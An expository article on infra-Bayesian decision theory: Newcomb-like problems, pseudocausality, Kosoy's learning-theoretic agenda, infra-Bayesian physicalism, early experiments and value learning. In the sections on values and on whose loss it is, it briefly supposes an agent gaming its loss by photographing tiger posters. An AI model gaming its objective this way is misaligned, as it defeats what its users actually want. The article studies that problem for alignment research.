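Gelb's definition of "optimal" compares whole policies, each with the prediction it produces, so it doesn't settle this dispute. A causal theorist can agree that an agent who could set its policy before Omega made the prediction should set it to "one box", and still hold that an agent standing in front of the boxes should take both. Using the model means assuming that the question of which policy to set in advance is the one that matters. That assumption is natural for an agent that meets Omega repeatedly and is judged on its average loss.

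Newcomb's problem is also a weak test of the fuzzy model. An ordinary environment in which taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000 gives each policy the same payoff as the fuzzy model does, so a standard learner would also settle on one box after trying each action a few times. An evidential decision theorist who is certain that Omega is right would make the same choice.

### Blackmail and a coin toss

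These approaches differ on a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He writes a letter claiming that either there are no termites and the owner will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. He sends it only if the claim is true.

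An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time, and an owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites. The policy doesn't affect whether there are termites. If losing $1 million counts as a loss of 1 and losing $1,000 as 0.001, paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.01.

In a second problem, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The loss is 1 for losing $100, 0 for gaining $10,000 and about 0.990 for breaking even. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 for paying and about 0.990 for refusing. On average, paying gains $4,950 and refusing gains nothing.

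The table gives the losses in the fuzzy model for one episode.

| Problem | Policy | True prediction | False prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Blackmail | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Mugging | Refuse | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 |

If an owner refuses but is predicted to pay, then with probability 0.99 the letter arrives, he refuses, and the contradiction removes that mass. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter, so he has nothing to refuse and suffers the full loss. The total is 0.01, the same as for the true prediction. If an owner pays but is predicted to refuse, the letter arrives only when there are termites, and paying then contradicts the prediction. In the other 99% of the mass, there are no termites, no letter and no loss. In the mugging, a false prediction about an agent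 who pays removes the heads branch and keeps half of the 0.990.

The model's worst cases equal the true expected losses in both problems, so it recommends refusing the blackmailer and paying the mugger. Causal decision theory recommends refusing both. This is right for the blackmail, because paying does nothing about the termites, but an agent that refuses the mugger forgoes the prize. Evidential decision theory gets both problems wrong. It recommends paying the blackmailer because, to an owner who holds the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound. After heads, it recommends refusing the mugger, because paying would cost $100 and the coin has already ruled out the prize. The infra-Bayesian agent pays the mugger because its update includes the loss it would have had on tails.

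An ordinary learner is likely to fail at blackmail too. Owners who get the letter lose $1,000 if they pay and $1 million if they refuse. If the blackmailer also foresees the learner's experiments, a learner that averages its losses after each letter will learn to pay. Bell and others proved a general result of this kind in 2021, which Aryal and colleagues cite. When the environment depends on the policy, learners that estimate the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies, roughly those whose actions still look best once the environment has adjusted to them. Such learners may never reach an optimal policy.

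### A prediction that the agent never gets to contradict

In another variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it acts. A policy must then specify what the agent does when the box is empty and when it is full.

The model succeeds if Omega leaves the box empty exactly when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw that the box was empty. The best policy is to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there. An agent with this policy always finds the box full and leaves with $1,001,000. This is also the best policy in the fuzzy model. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes in either case, so would find the million missing.

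The model fails if Omega instead puts $1 million in the box exactly when it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The loss is 0 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| If empty | If full | Loss in the problem | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0 | 1 |
| Take both | Take one | 0 | 0.999 |
| Take one | Take both | 1 | 1 |
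| Take both | Take both | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the real problem, either policy that takes one box when it is full earns the million. In the model, nature can falsely predict that the agent would take both boxes and leave the box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. The lowest worst-case loss in the model is therefore 0.999, although a loss of 0 is achievable in the real problem. The model also gives no reason to prefer taking one box when it is full, so an agent can have no regret against the model and still earn only $1,000 every time.

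### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates this case from the others is pseudocausality. Call a complete episode compatible with a policy if the policy would have taken the same actions, given the same observations. A Newcombian problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that

for every policy π, if all the episodes that π can actually produce are compatible with π*, then π is also optimal.

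In other words, every bad policy must differ from π* in some situation that sometimes arises under the bad policy. In the original Newcomb's problem, the condition holds because π* takes one box and the other policy always takes both. Someone who pays the blackmailer does so in 99% of episodes, and someone who refuses the mugger does so in half of them. Both actions are incompatible with the optimal policy, so the condition holds in those problems too.

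The full-box variant has two optimal policies, and the final clause, "then π is also optimal", is false whichever one is π*. Let π* be "both if empty, one if full". The policy of always taking both can produce only one episode, in which the agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. This episode is compatible with π*, which also takes both when the box is empty, but always taking both has a loss of 0.999 and is not optimal. If π* is "always one", the policy "one if empty, both if full" can produce only an episode in which the agent sees an empty box and gets no money. This episode is compatible with π*, but the policy has a loss of 1.

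Gelb's theorem covers problems that satisfy pseudocausality, when the agent faces the problem in an endless series of episodes and the discount γ applies once per episode. As γ approaches 1, the smallest worst-case loss in the fuzzy model approaches the smallest expected loss in the problem. If a family of policies, one for each γ, has a loss in the model that approaches the model's optimum, then its loss in the problem also approaches the problem's optimum.

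The proof bounds the model's optimum from both sides. Nature can always make true predictions, so a policy's worst-case loss in the model is at least its expected loss in the problem. For the other bound, suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. By pseudocausality, if nature's choice for an episode makes the agent lose more than the true optimum, some of the mass must end in contradiction. Only finitely many of nature's choices matter, so there is a number α below 1 such that each harmful episode keeps at most a share α of the mass. After m harmful episodes, at most αᵐ remains, which caps the total loss. Those m episodes also raise the discounted loss by at most 1 − γᵐ. For a patient agent, with γ close to 1, the increase is therefore small for every m, because 1 − γᵐ stays small until m is large enough to make αᵐ small.

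For example, if α = 0.9 and the true optimum is 0, the smaller of these two bounds is never more than about 0.03 when γ = 0.999, or about 0.0007 when γ = 0.99999.

The term matches Appel's class of pseudocausal hypotheses. In such a hypothesis, a predictor can be wrong only if there is some chance that the error will be revealed. The full-box problem needs one of Appel's acausal hypotheses, in which the agent's policy would help select the initial state and so exclude false predictions from the start.

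### A predictor that makes mistakes

Adding a small amount of noise fixes the full-box problem. Suppose that when Omega predicts the agent would take both boxes on seeing them full, it still puts the million in with probability 0.1. The agent can now leave with as much as $1,001,000, so the loss scale shifts slightly. The loss is 0 for that amount, about 0.001 for $1 million, about 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

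The policy of taking both boxes if the million is missing and one box if it is there has a true expected loss of 0.001. If nature falsely predicts that the agent always takes both, the box is empty with probability 0.9, and the agent loses 0.999. With probability 0.1 the box is full and the agent takes one, which contradicts the prediction and removes that probability mass. The worst-case loss for one episode is therefore 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.899. Always taking both boxes has the same worst-case loss, so the agent has no reason to prefer either policy in a single episode.

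Over several episodes the two policies separate. After k false predictions, only a share of 0.9ᵏ of the mass remains, and this share multiplies the losses from all the episodes. If nature makes k false predictions in n episodes, the mean loss per episode is

0.9ᵏ × (0.999k + 0.001(n − k)) / n

The table uses the k that gives the largest result.

| Episodes | False predictions | One if full, both if empty | Always both |
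|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.899 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.899 |

Nature never gains from more than about nine false predictions, however long the agent plays. The agent's worst-case loss therefore falls towards the true optimum of 0.001. An agent that always takes both boxes can't contradict a prediction that it will, and its worst-case loss doesn't change.

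Better predictors make this process slower. With noise of 0.1, the worst-case loss of the better policy falls below 0.1 after 35 episodes. With noise of 0.001, it takes about 3,700 episodes, because nature can make around a thousand false predictions before the loss of mass outweighs the harm. With no noise, the worst-case loss never falls below 0.1. A nearly perfect Omega therefore gives the agent the weakest guarantee, even though in reality it rewards the agent almost every time.

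### How close is this to functional decision theory?

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. This gives an optimal policy in every example above. Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage of being defined well enough to run as code in a learning agent. Aryal and colleagues have since run a small version on Newcomb's problem. The overview of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents the examples as cases where the theory is optimal and the causal and evidential theories fail.

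The examples support this, except for the noiseless full-box problem, but the approximation has conditions. One condition is that the problem must sometimes be repeated. In the original Newcomb's problem, the blackmail and the mugging, a single episode is enough for the model to find the best policy. When the agent rarely gets to contradict a false prediction, the guarantee becomes useful only after many episodes. Functional decision theory gives its answer for a single encounter in these cases too.

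The agent also needs the right hypothesis. The function ν is part of the model, so the modeller has to supply Omega's rule, its error rate and the contents of the boxes. By Gelb's theorem, an agent who plans well with this model will do well in the problem. The theorem doesn't cover how an agent would find the model among many others, and the regret bounds in the previous section concern models with credal sets. Critics of functional decision theory complain that it doesn't specify which parts of the world depend on the agent's decision procedure. Gelb's formalism specifies this only because the modeller has written it into ν, which weakens the contrast between the two approaches.

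The construction also grows quickly, because the hidden state must be able to hold any policy the agent might follow. Newcomb's problem has two policies and its transparent variants have four, but the five-step episodes in the previous section have billions.

A commenter on Gelb's post asked whether the decision rule was new. Joseph Halpern had studied weighted sets of probability distributions, in which each distribution has a weight between 0 and 1. A contribution is equivalent to one of these weighted distributions, with its total mass as the weight. Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed that an agent should minimise its largest weighted regret over such a set. The commenter suspected that this was equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss over a set of contributions.

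The reply was that the two rules differ. For each distribution, Halpern and Leung weight the agent's regret, meaning the gap between its loss and the smallest loss possible under that distribution, while infra-Bayesians weight the loss itself. Suppose distribution P has a weight of 1 and Q has a weight of 0.5.

| Option | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Largest weighted loss | Largest weighted regret |
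|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The infra-Bayesian rule picks B and Halpern and Leung's rule picks A.

Another argument in the reply was that minimising regret in this sense works badly for learning. The nearest equivalent in learning is the hindsight standard used for adversarial bandits, but meeting that standard in Markov decision processes requires too much data, as Tian and colleagues showed with their combination lock. According to the reply, even for bandits the standard relies on a hidden assumption that the adversary is oblivious, meaning that its choices would have been the same if the agent had acted differently.

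Newcomb's problem violates that assumption. An agent that takes one box and finds the million would have had $1,000 more if it had taken both boxes with the same contents, so its hindsight regret is positive in every episode. An agent that takes both boxes has no regret but gets only $1,000. Hindsight regret reproduces the causal theorist's argument for taking both boxes, whereas in the fuzzy model the empty box counts against the policy that brings it about.

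## What do alignment researchers want from these models?

Kosoy studies infra-POMDPs as part of the project she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which is to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She hopes researchers could use such a theory to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its users want. If they can't find a proof, they might reach well-supported conjectures, as cryptographers do about codes.

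A regret bound would be one step in such a proof. If a true hypothesis guarantees an average loss of 0.1 and the agent's regret against it is at most 0.02 per round, the agent's expected average loss is at most 0.12, even if nobody can predict the rest of the world. This matters for safety only if the hypothesis is true, the agent's exploration does no lasting harm, and the loss measures what people care about. Kosoy accepts that someone still has to justify a proof's assumptions. She points out that a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone whose password is their birthday. But she prefers checking stated assumptions to trusting a chain of informal arguments, each of which may have unstated ones.

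### Starting from AIXI

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI has a prior over all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and it takes the actions with the highest expected utility. The agenda identifies five gaps in this model.

| Gap in AIXI | Proposed remedy | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No computer can run it | A prior that favours simple hypotheses, covers realistic worlds and allows fast planning | Open |
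| It has no guarantee for any particular world | Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian hypotheses | Proofs for bandits and for infra-MDPs with episodes |
| Its goals concern only its own observations | Losses that depend on the hidden states of an infra-POMDP | Definitions and examples |
| It judges simplicity from its own viewpoint | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | A formal framework with an awkward restriction on values |
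| It doesn't explain which real systems are agents | A measure of how agentic a policy is | A definition, some simple properties and conjectures |

Kosoy also counts the update rule and the treatment of Newcomb's problem among the results so far. She doesn't see how any other approach to non-realizability could reproduce the Newcomb result or physicalism.

Very few people work on this. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, Kosoy describes the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) as a team of two, herself and Appel. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, funded by the British research agency ARIA and several charitable sources. The request was for a third researcher's salary, and it raised nothing. CORAL's three main topics are learning that exploits the way the world divides into parts, agents that reason about their own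 computations, and interactions between agents. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a catalogue of safety research, lists six papers under the agenda. Kosoy still takes on students, and the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to a January 2026 call for applicants.

### Values and other agents

An infra-POMDP can serve as a partial hypothesis for an agent much smaller than its world. Kosoy also wants to use infra-POMDPs to express what an agent values, which may include things it can't observe. The tiger group cares about the tigers themselves, but an agent whose loss depended only on photographs could achieve a low loss by pointing the cameras at a poster of a tiger. Kosoy's own example is an agent that cares how many people suffer from malaria, most of whom it will never observe.

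In Kosoy's proposal, the loss depends on the hidden states of an infra-POMDP that leaves most of the world unspecified. A full hypothesis is a more detailed model, with a map from its states to those of the infra-POMDP. For example, one model might track every tiger's age and another only the number of tigers. The maps determine whether the tiger population still exists in each state of either model, so the same loss function applies to both.

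Such losses are harder to learn about, and an agent that can't observe its loss may fail to learn even in a world without traps. The vocabulary can also limit what the agent can expect. In the tiger model with cameras, the probability of a photograph after a first year of patrols is exactly 0.658, so no hypothesis that fits this model can allow for better cameras. Kosoy calls a vocabulary "undogmatic" if it rules out no observable environment. In 2023 she didn't know whether a finite undogmatic vocabulary could also make learning possible and express values that don't reduce to observations. She later added that there are many examples, including finite ones.

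Infra-Bayesian hypotheses also help when the unknown part of the world is another agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can treat the other as nature. According to Kosoy, two infra-Bayesian agents that can randomise will converge to a Nash equilibrium if their hypotheses include the right infra-MDPs. Neither agent needs an exact model of the other, which avoids the problem of each having to contain the other.

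Cooperation is harder to model. Suppose an agent plays a game with exact copies of itself and doesn't know in advance which role it will get. The copies' behavior depends on the agent's policy, as Omega's does in Newcomb's problem. The hidden state therefore has to contain the relevant part of the policy. Kosoy notes that no infra-POMDP with finitely many states can express this hypothesis. She leaves open the problem of finding a class that contains such hypotheses and can be learned efficiently.

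### A language for infra-POMDPs

An infra-Bayesian version of AIXI requires a measure of how simple an infra-POMDP is. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, which develops an idea of Kosoy's, proposes a formal language for this purpose. A set of sentences in the language describes the initial state and the transitions, and hypotheses with shorter descriptions get more weight in the prior.

The language includes coins with given probabilities. "Or" combines two sets of distributions and adds all their mixtures, so "a coin with probability 0.08 or a coin with probability 0.2" expresses the whole interval of extinction risks for unpatrolled tigers. "And" takes the intersection of two sets. The article's first example is an ordinary MDP with two states and two actions, one that keeps the current state and one that switches it. Describing this MDP takes nine sentences, one for the initial state and eight for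 the transitions.

Because "or" adds mixtures, some rules of ordinary logic fail. "The risk is 0.1, and it is 0.08 or 0.2" is consistent, since 0.1 lies between 0.08 and 0.2. In ordinary logic, this is equivalent to "the risk is 0.1 and 0.08, or it is 0.1 and 0.2". In the new language, no full probability distribution satisfies the second statement. It is partly contradictory because at least 0.02 of the probability mass is always missing.

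If a set of sentences fits no infra-POMDP, the agent discards it. A set may also fit several infra-POMDPs with different causal laws. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* suggests either excluding such sets or combining the laws into one by taking all their mixtures.

The larger aim was a higher-order logic, which can also make statements about statements. Such a logic needs a semantics, a rule that assigns a mathematical space to each type of object and a map between spaces to each operation. The first candidate uses continuous maps, but "and" is not continuous. For example, if one statement puts a temperature at exactly 20 degrees and another puts it at exactly 20.001 degrees, they contradict each other. They still do however close the second number gets to 20, but the contradiction disappears when the numbers are equal.

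The article considers several other candidates, but none works. It leaves open whether the obstacle is technical or a sign of something deeper. A first-order version on finite sets does work and is enough for all the article's examples. It avoids the temperature problem because a finite set has no points that approach one another. Higher-order logic can't avoid the problem this way, because even a finite set of states has a continuum of possible statements about it.

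The article also mentions an approach that doesn't need the logic. A program can consult an unspecified source of answers, called an oracle. The hypothesis then contains every environment the program would produce with some oracle, along with all mixtures of those environments. A shorter program means a simpler hypothesis.

### Removing the agent's viewpoint

AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program that generates the agent's observations. Scientists judge simplicity differently. The laws of physics are short when they refer to particles and fields, but Kosoy says they would be "horrifically complicated" if they had to predict the colours at each point on someone's retina. She calls AIXI's approach Cartesian privilege, because the agent gives its own viewpoint a special place in the universe.

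Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy's attempt to remove this privilege. She published it in November 2021, according to *Infra-Bayesianism*. Its hypotheses describe the universe and which computations it runs, and the agent is one of those computations. Physicalism uses the same kind of sets as a fuzzy infra-POMDP, but it isn't just a larger infra-POMDP, because an infra-POMDP has the agent's actions and observations built in. Kosoy thinks there may also be a natural way to carry losses on hidden states over to physicalism.

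Kosoy expects physicalism to help an AI and its user agree about the world. Suppose Alice has much more influence than Bob. If each puts their own viewpoint first, Alice has more reason than Bob to suspect that someone is simulating her experiences. But if Alice watches Bob closely, a simulation of her experiences has to include him too, and a physicalist Bob would take this into account. Kosoy conjectures, so far only informally, that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar beliefs.

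The framework imposes what Kosoy calls a "bizarre constraint" on values, the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, an agent can't count the running of any computation as bad, even a simulation of a person in pain. Less than two years later, in a review of her own article, Kosoy called this by far the framework's biggest problem and reported a proposed solution, which she had published only as a short note.

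### The first experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only bandits and Newcomb-like games, which it treats as problems without states. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite set of pairs, each a measure and a constant, and keeps only the corners of the set. Updating creates no new corners, so the set doesn't grow. As a check, they gave the agent a single prior instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandits.

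In the first real comparison, the left arm's expected loss could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and the right arm's anything from 0.2 to 0.6, with new values in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the right arm, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.6. Each classical agent was certain of one extreme value for each arm's loss. An agent certain that the left arm's loss is 0.3 and the right arm's is 0.6 always chooses left. Its regret relative to the better arm in the true environment can reach 0.5 per round, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent's can't exceed 0.3.

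Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the right arm. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, and that the modeller doesn't need to choose a prior when using the worst-case rule. It doesn't show an advantage over a sensible Bayesian, although Aryal and colleagues claim in their title that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical ones.

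The difference in rewards is clearer in the second comparison, because it includes a disaster a thousand times worse than an ordinary loss. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also occasionally gives −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays better, but none to whether the world is risky. The table compares its regret, measured against the best policy for the true world, with that of Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

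| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Posterior sampling hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

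These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of disaster whenever the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each such pull then adds 9.6 to the expected regret, and choosing the poorer arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The median infra-Bayesian run in a risky world thus contained one pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, the agent chose the poorer arm in about 99 of the 100 rounds. In both kinds of world, it avoided whichever arm seemed to pay better.

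On these figures, avoiding the better-paying arm reduces average regret whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian who put that chance well above 4% would avoid the arm too. The gap in the table is large only because the Bayesian there thinks risky worlds are rare when almost every world is risky.

For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box brings 10α dollars on average, and taking both brings 10(1 − α) + 1 dollars, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The best average is $6 with a predictor that guesses at random, $5.50 when α is 0.55, and $10 with a perfect predictor. The agent matched the best average at every accuracy tested. The paper reports similar success in two other games with predictors, including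 some versions that require the agent to randomise.

The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and the worst-case rule did not affect its choice. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies and accounted for how the predictor would respond to each, and any other method that did this would also take one box.

None of these experiments has hidden states or decisions that affect later rounds, so they don't test infra-POMDPs in any interesting sense. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that they used small sets of hypotheses and that regret still grows in proportion to time. They say work on multi-step problems is under way. So far, they have shown that the basic operations run on a computer and give the results the theory predicts.

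### Too much caution, or too much choice?

In the safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up more than half of the reward it could have earned, because it guarded against a danger that was absent. This illustrates a common objection, that planning for the worst case makes an agent too timid.

This happened because the agent had a single hypothesis that covered both safe and risky worlds. If "the world is safe" were a separate hypothesis, an agent with low regret against it would have to choose the higher-reward arm in the long run. It would sometimes hit the trap while finding out whether the world is safe, but in this problem it could continue afterwards. The reply doesn't work for disasters that end the run, because in those cases the theory leaves how cautious the agent should be to its prior.

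In her later review, Kosoy reports a conjecture that a set of axioms singles out the worst-case rule. She doesn't claim to have proved that the rule is right, but she writes that the conjecture, if true, would "go a long way to allaying any concerns" about the rule.

A related objection is that using sets of probabilities only replaces one difficult choice with another, because someone still has to choose the sets. In the first bandit experiment, the guarantee of 0.6 does not hold if the right arm's expected loss can reach 0.8. A modeller can widen the intervals, but that weakens the guarantee. In defence of sets, choosing an interval requires less knowledge than choosing a prior. A modeller who puts a prior on the values from 0.2 to 0.6 assumes the same limits and also has to say how likely the values between them are.

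A small error in the sets also needn't ruin the guarantee. In what learning theorists call the agnostic approach, the guaranteed performance gets worse in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy sketches how to express this within infra-Bayesianism by turning each exact hypothesis into a law that also allows for nearby environments. An agent could then tolerate a slightly wrong hypothesis, but it would still need one close to the true environment. How to choose a large class of useful hypotheses remains the agenda's main unsolved problem, which Kosoy called "very much open" in her later review.

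### Large worlds and neural networks

The known algorithms need far too much data and computation for realistic problems. Kosoy points out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects in the world. Thirty objects with two possible conditions each give more than a billion states. With that many states, two actions and five steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy's bound for visible states takes about 6 × 10³⁰ episodes to fall to 0.1 per episode. Planning is also a problem. If the world may contain traps, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard with only a few simple hypotheses.

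Kosoy answers that the real world has structure that a list of states ignores. She describes a language for building large MDPs out of smaller ones, either by placing parts that don't affect each other side by side or by stacking processes that run on different timescales. The time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description, so a huge number of states isn't always an obstacle. But the language covers only exact probabilities and very neatly structured worlds, and in 2023 she still listed an infra-Bayesian version and regret bounds as future work. CORAL now lists this kind of compositional learning among its main topics.

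The theory is also far from the neural networks that AI companies train. Will Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy in 2023, said her work contrasts starkly with the experimental approach of the leading laboratories. One reader commented that the agenda was "aesthetically nice" but judged safety research based on AIXI to be "overrated as a way to reduce existential risk" compared with plans to automate alignment research. Another reader disagreed and asked of automated research, "who is thinking hard about what those armies of researchers are supposed to do?"

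Kosoy gives two reasons for working on theory despite this distance. The first is that experiments alone can't show whether a result will hold for new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. The second is that if people don't understand some aspect of agency, any AI they build will either lack it or have it for reasons nobody understands. She argues that an AI without it would probably be too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and that an AI that has it for unknown reasons would probably be misaligned. The second argument assumes that developers can't make up for a lack of understanding by testing and correcting their systems, which supporters of the experimental approach dispute.

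The two approaches may eventually converge. Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn from something like the rich and simple prior she is looking for. She gives research on this lower priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable. Her plan allows the final system to resemble deep learning closely or not at all.

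Another difficulty is time. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would arrive in time. *Announcing AIXI Labs* argues for publishing openly because there is probably too little time left for the group's theoretical work to speed up AI capabilities. The group is also interested in robust learning for worlds outside an agent's hypotheses. If its argument is right, such work may also come too late to shape the design of the most advanced systems.

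### Whose loss is it?

A regret bound applies to whatever loss function the designers choose, including a harmful one. For example, if an agent manages a tiger reserve and its loss depends on the number of tiger photographs, it could still fill the reserve with tiger posters even with a perfect regret guarantee.

Kosoy's proposed solution is a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, in which the AI works out its user's goals and pursues them more effectively than the user could. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would identify the agents in it. It would recognise its user by their close interaction when the AI was first switched on, for example if the two were in a room together and could observe each other. It would then infer the user's utility function and choose a policy that achieves high utility, averaged over the hypotheses. The AI would base this inference only on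 the user as they were before it could influence them, so it would have no incentive to change what the user wants.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy replies that such a function is contrived, because describing it takes about as much information as describing the behaviour. Her measure of agency is based on finding a simple utility function and a simple prior under which the behaviour does well. This rules out the most trivial explanations, but more than one good explanation may remain. She conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function apart from minor differences, but later noted that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might be true.

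People are also not ideal agents, so the AI would have to infer their goals from imperfect choices. Kosoy attributes much human irrationality to limited computation, limited information or noise, because people tend to change their behaviour once they learn it is irrational. She admits that the theory may need extending if people turn out to consist of several agents or to have preferences that change over time.

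Physicalism adds another difficulty. If people don't reason as physicalist agents, the AI would have to translate their values into physicalist terms. Under the original monotonicity principle, that translation would ignore any wish that certain computations never run. Kosoy suggests that this omission might not matter much, since the AI would have no strong incentive to run those computations.
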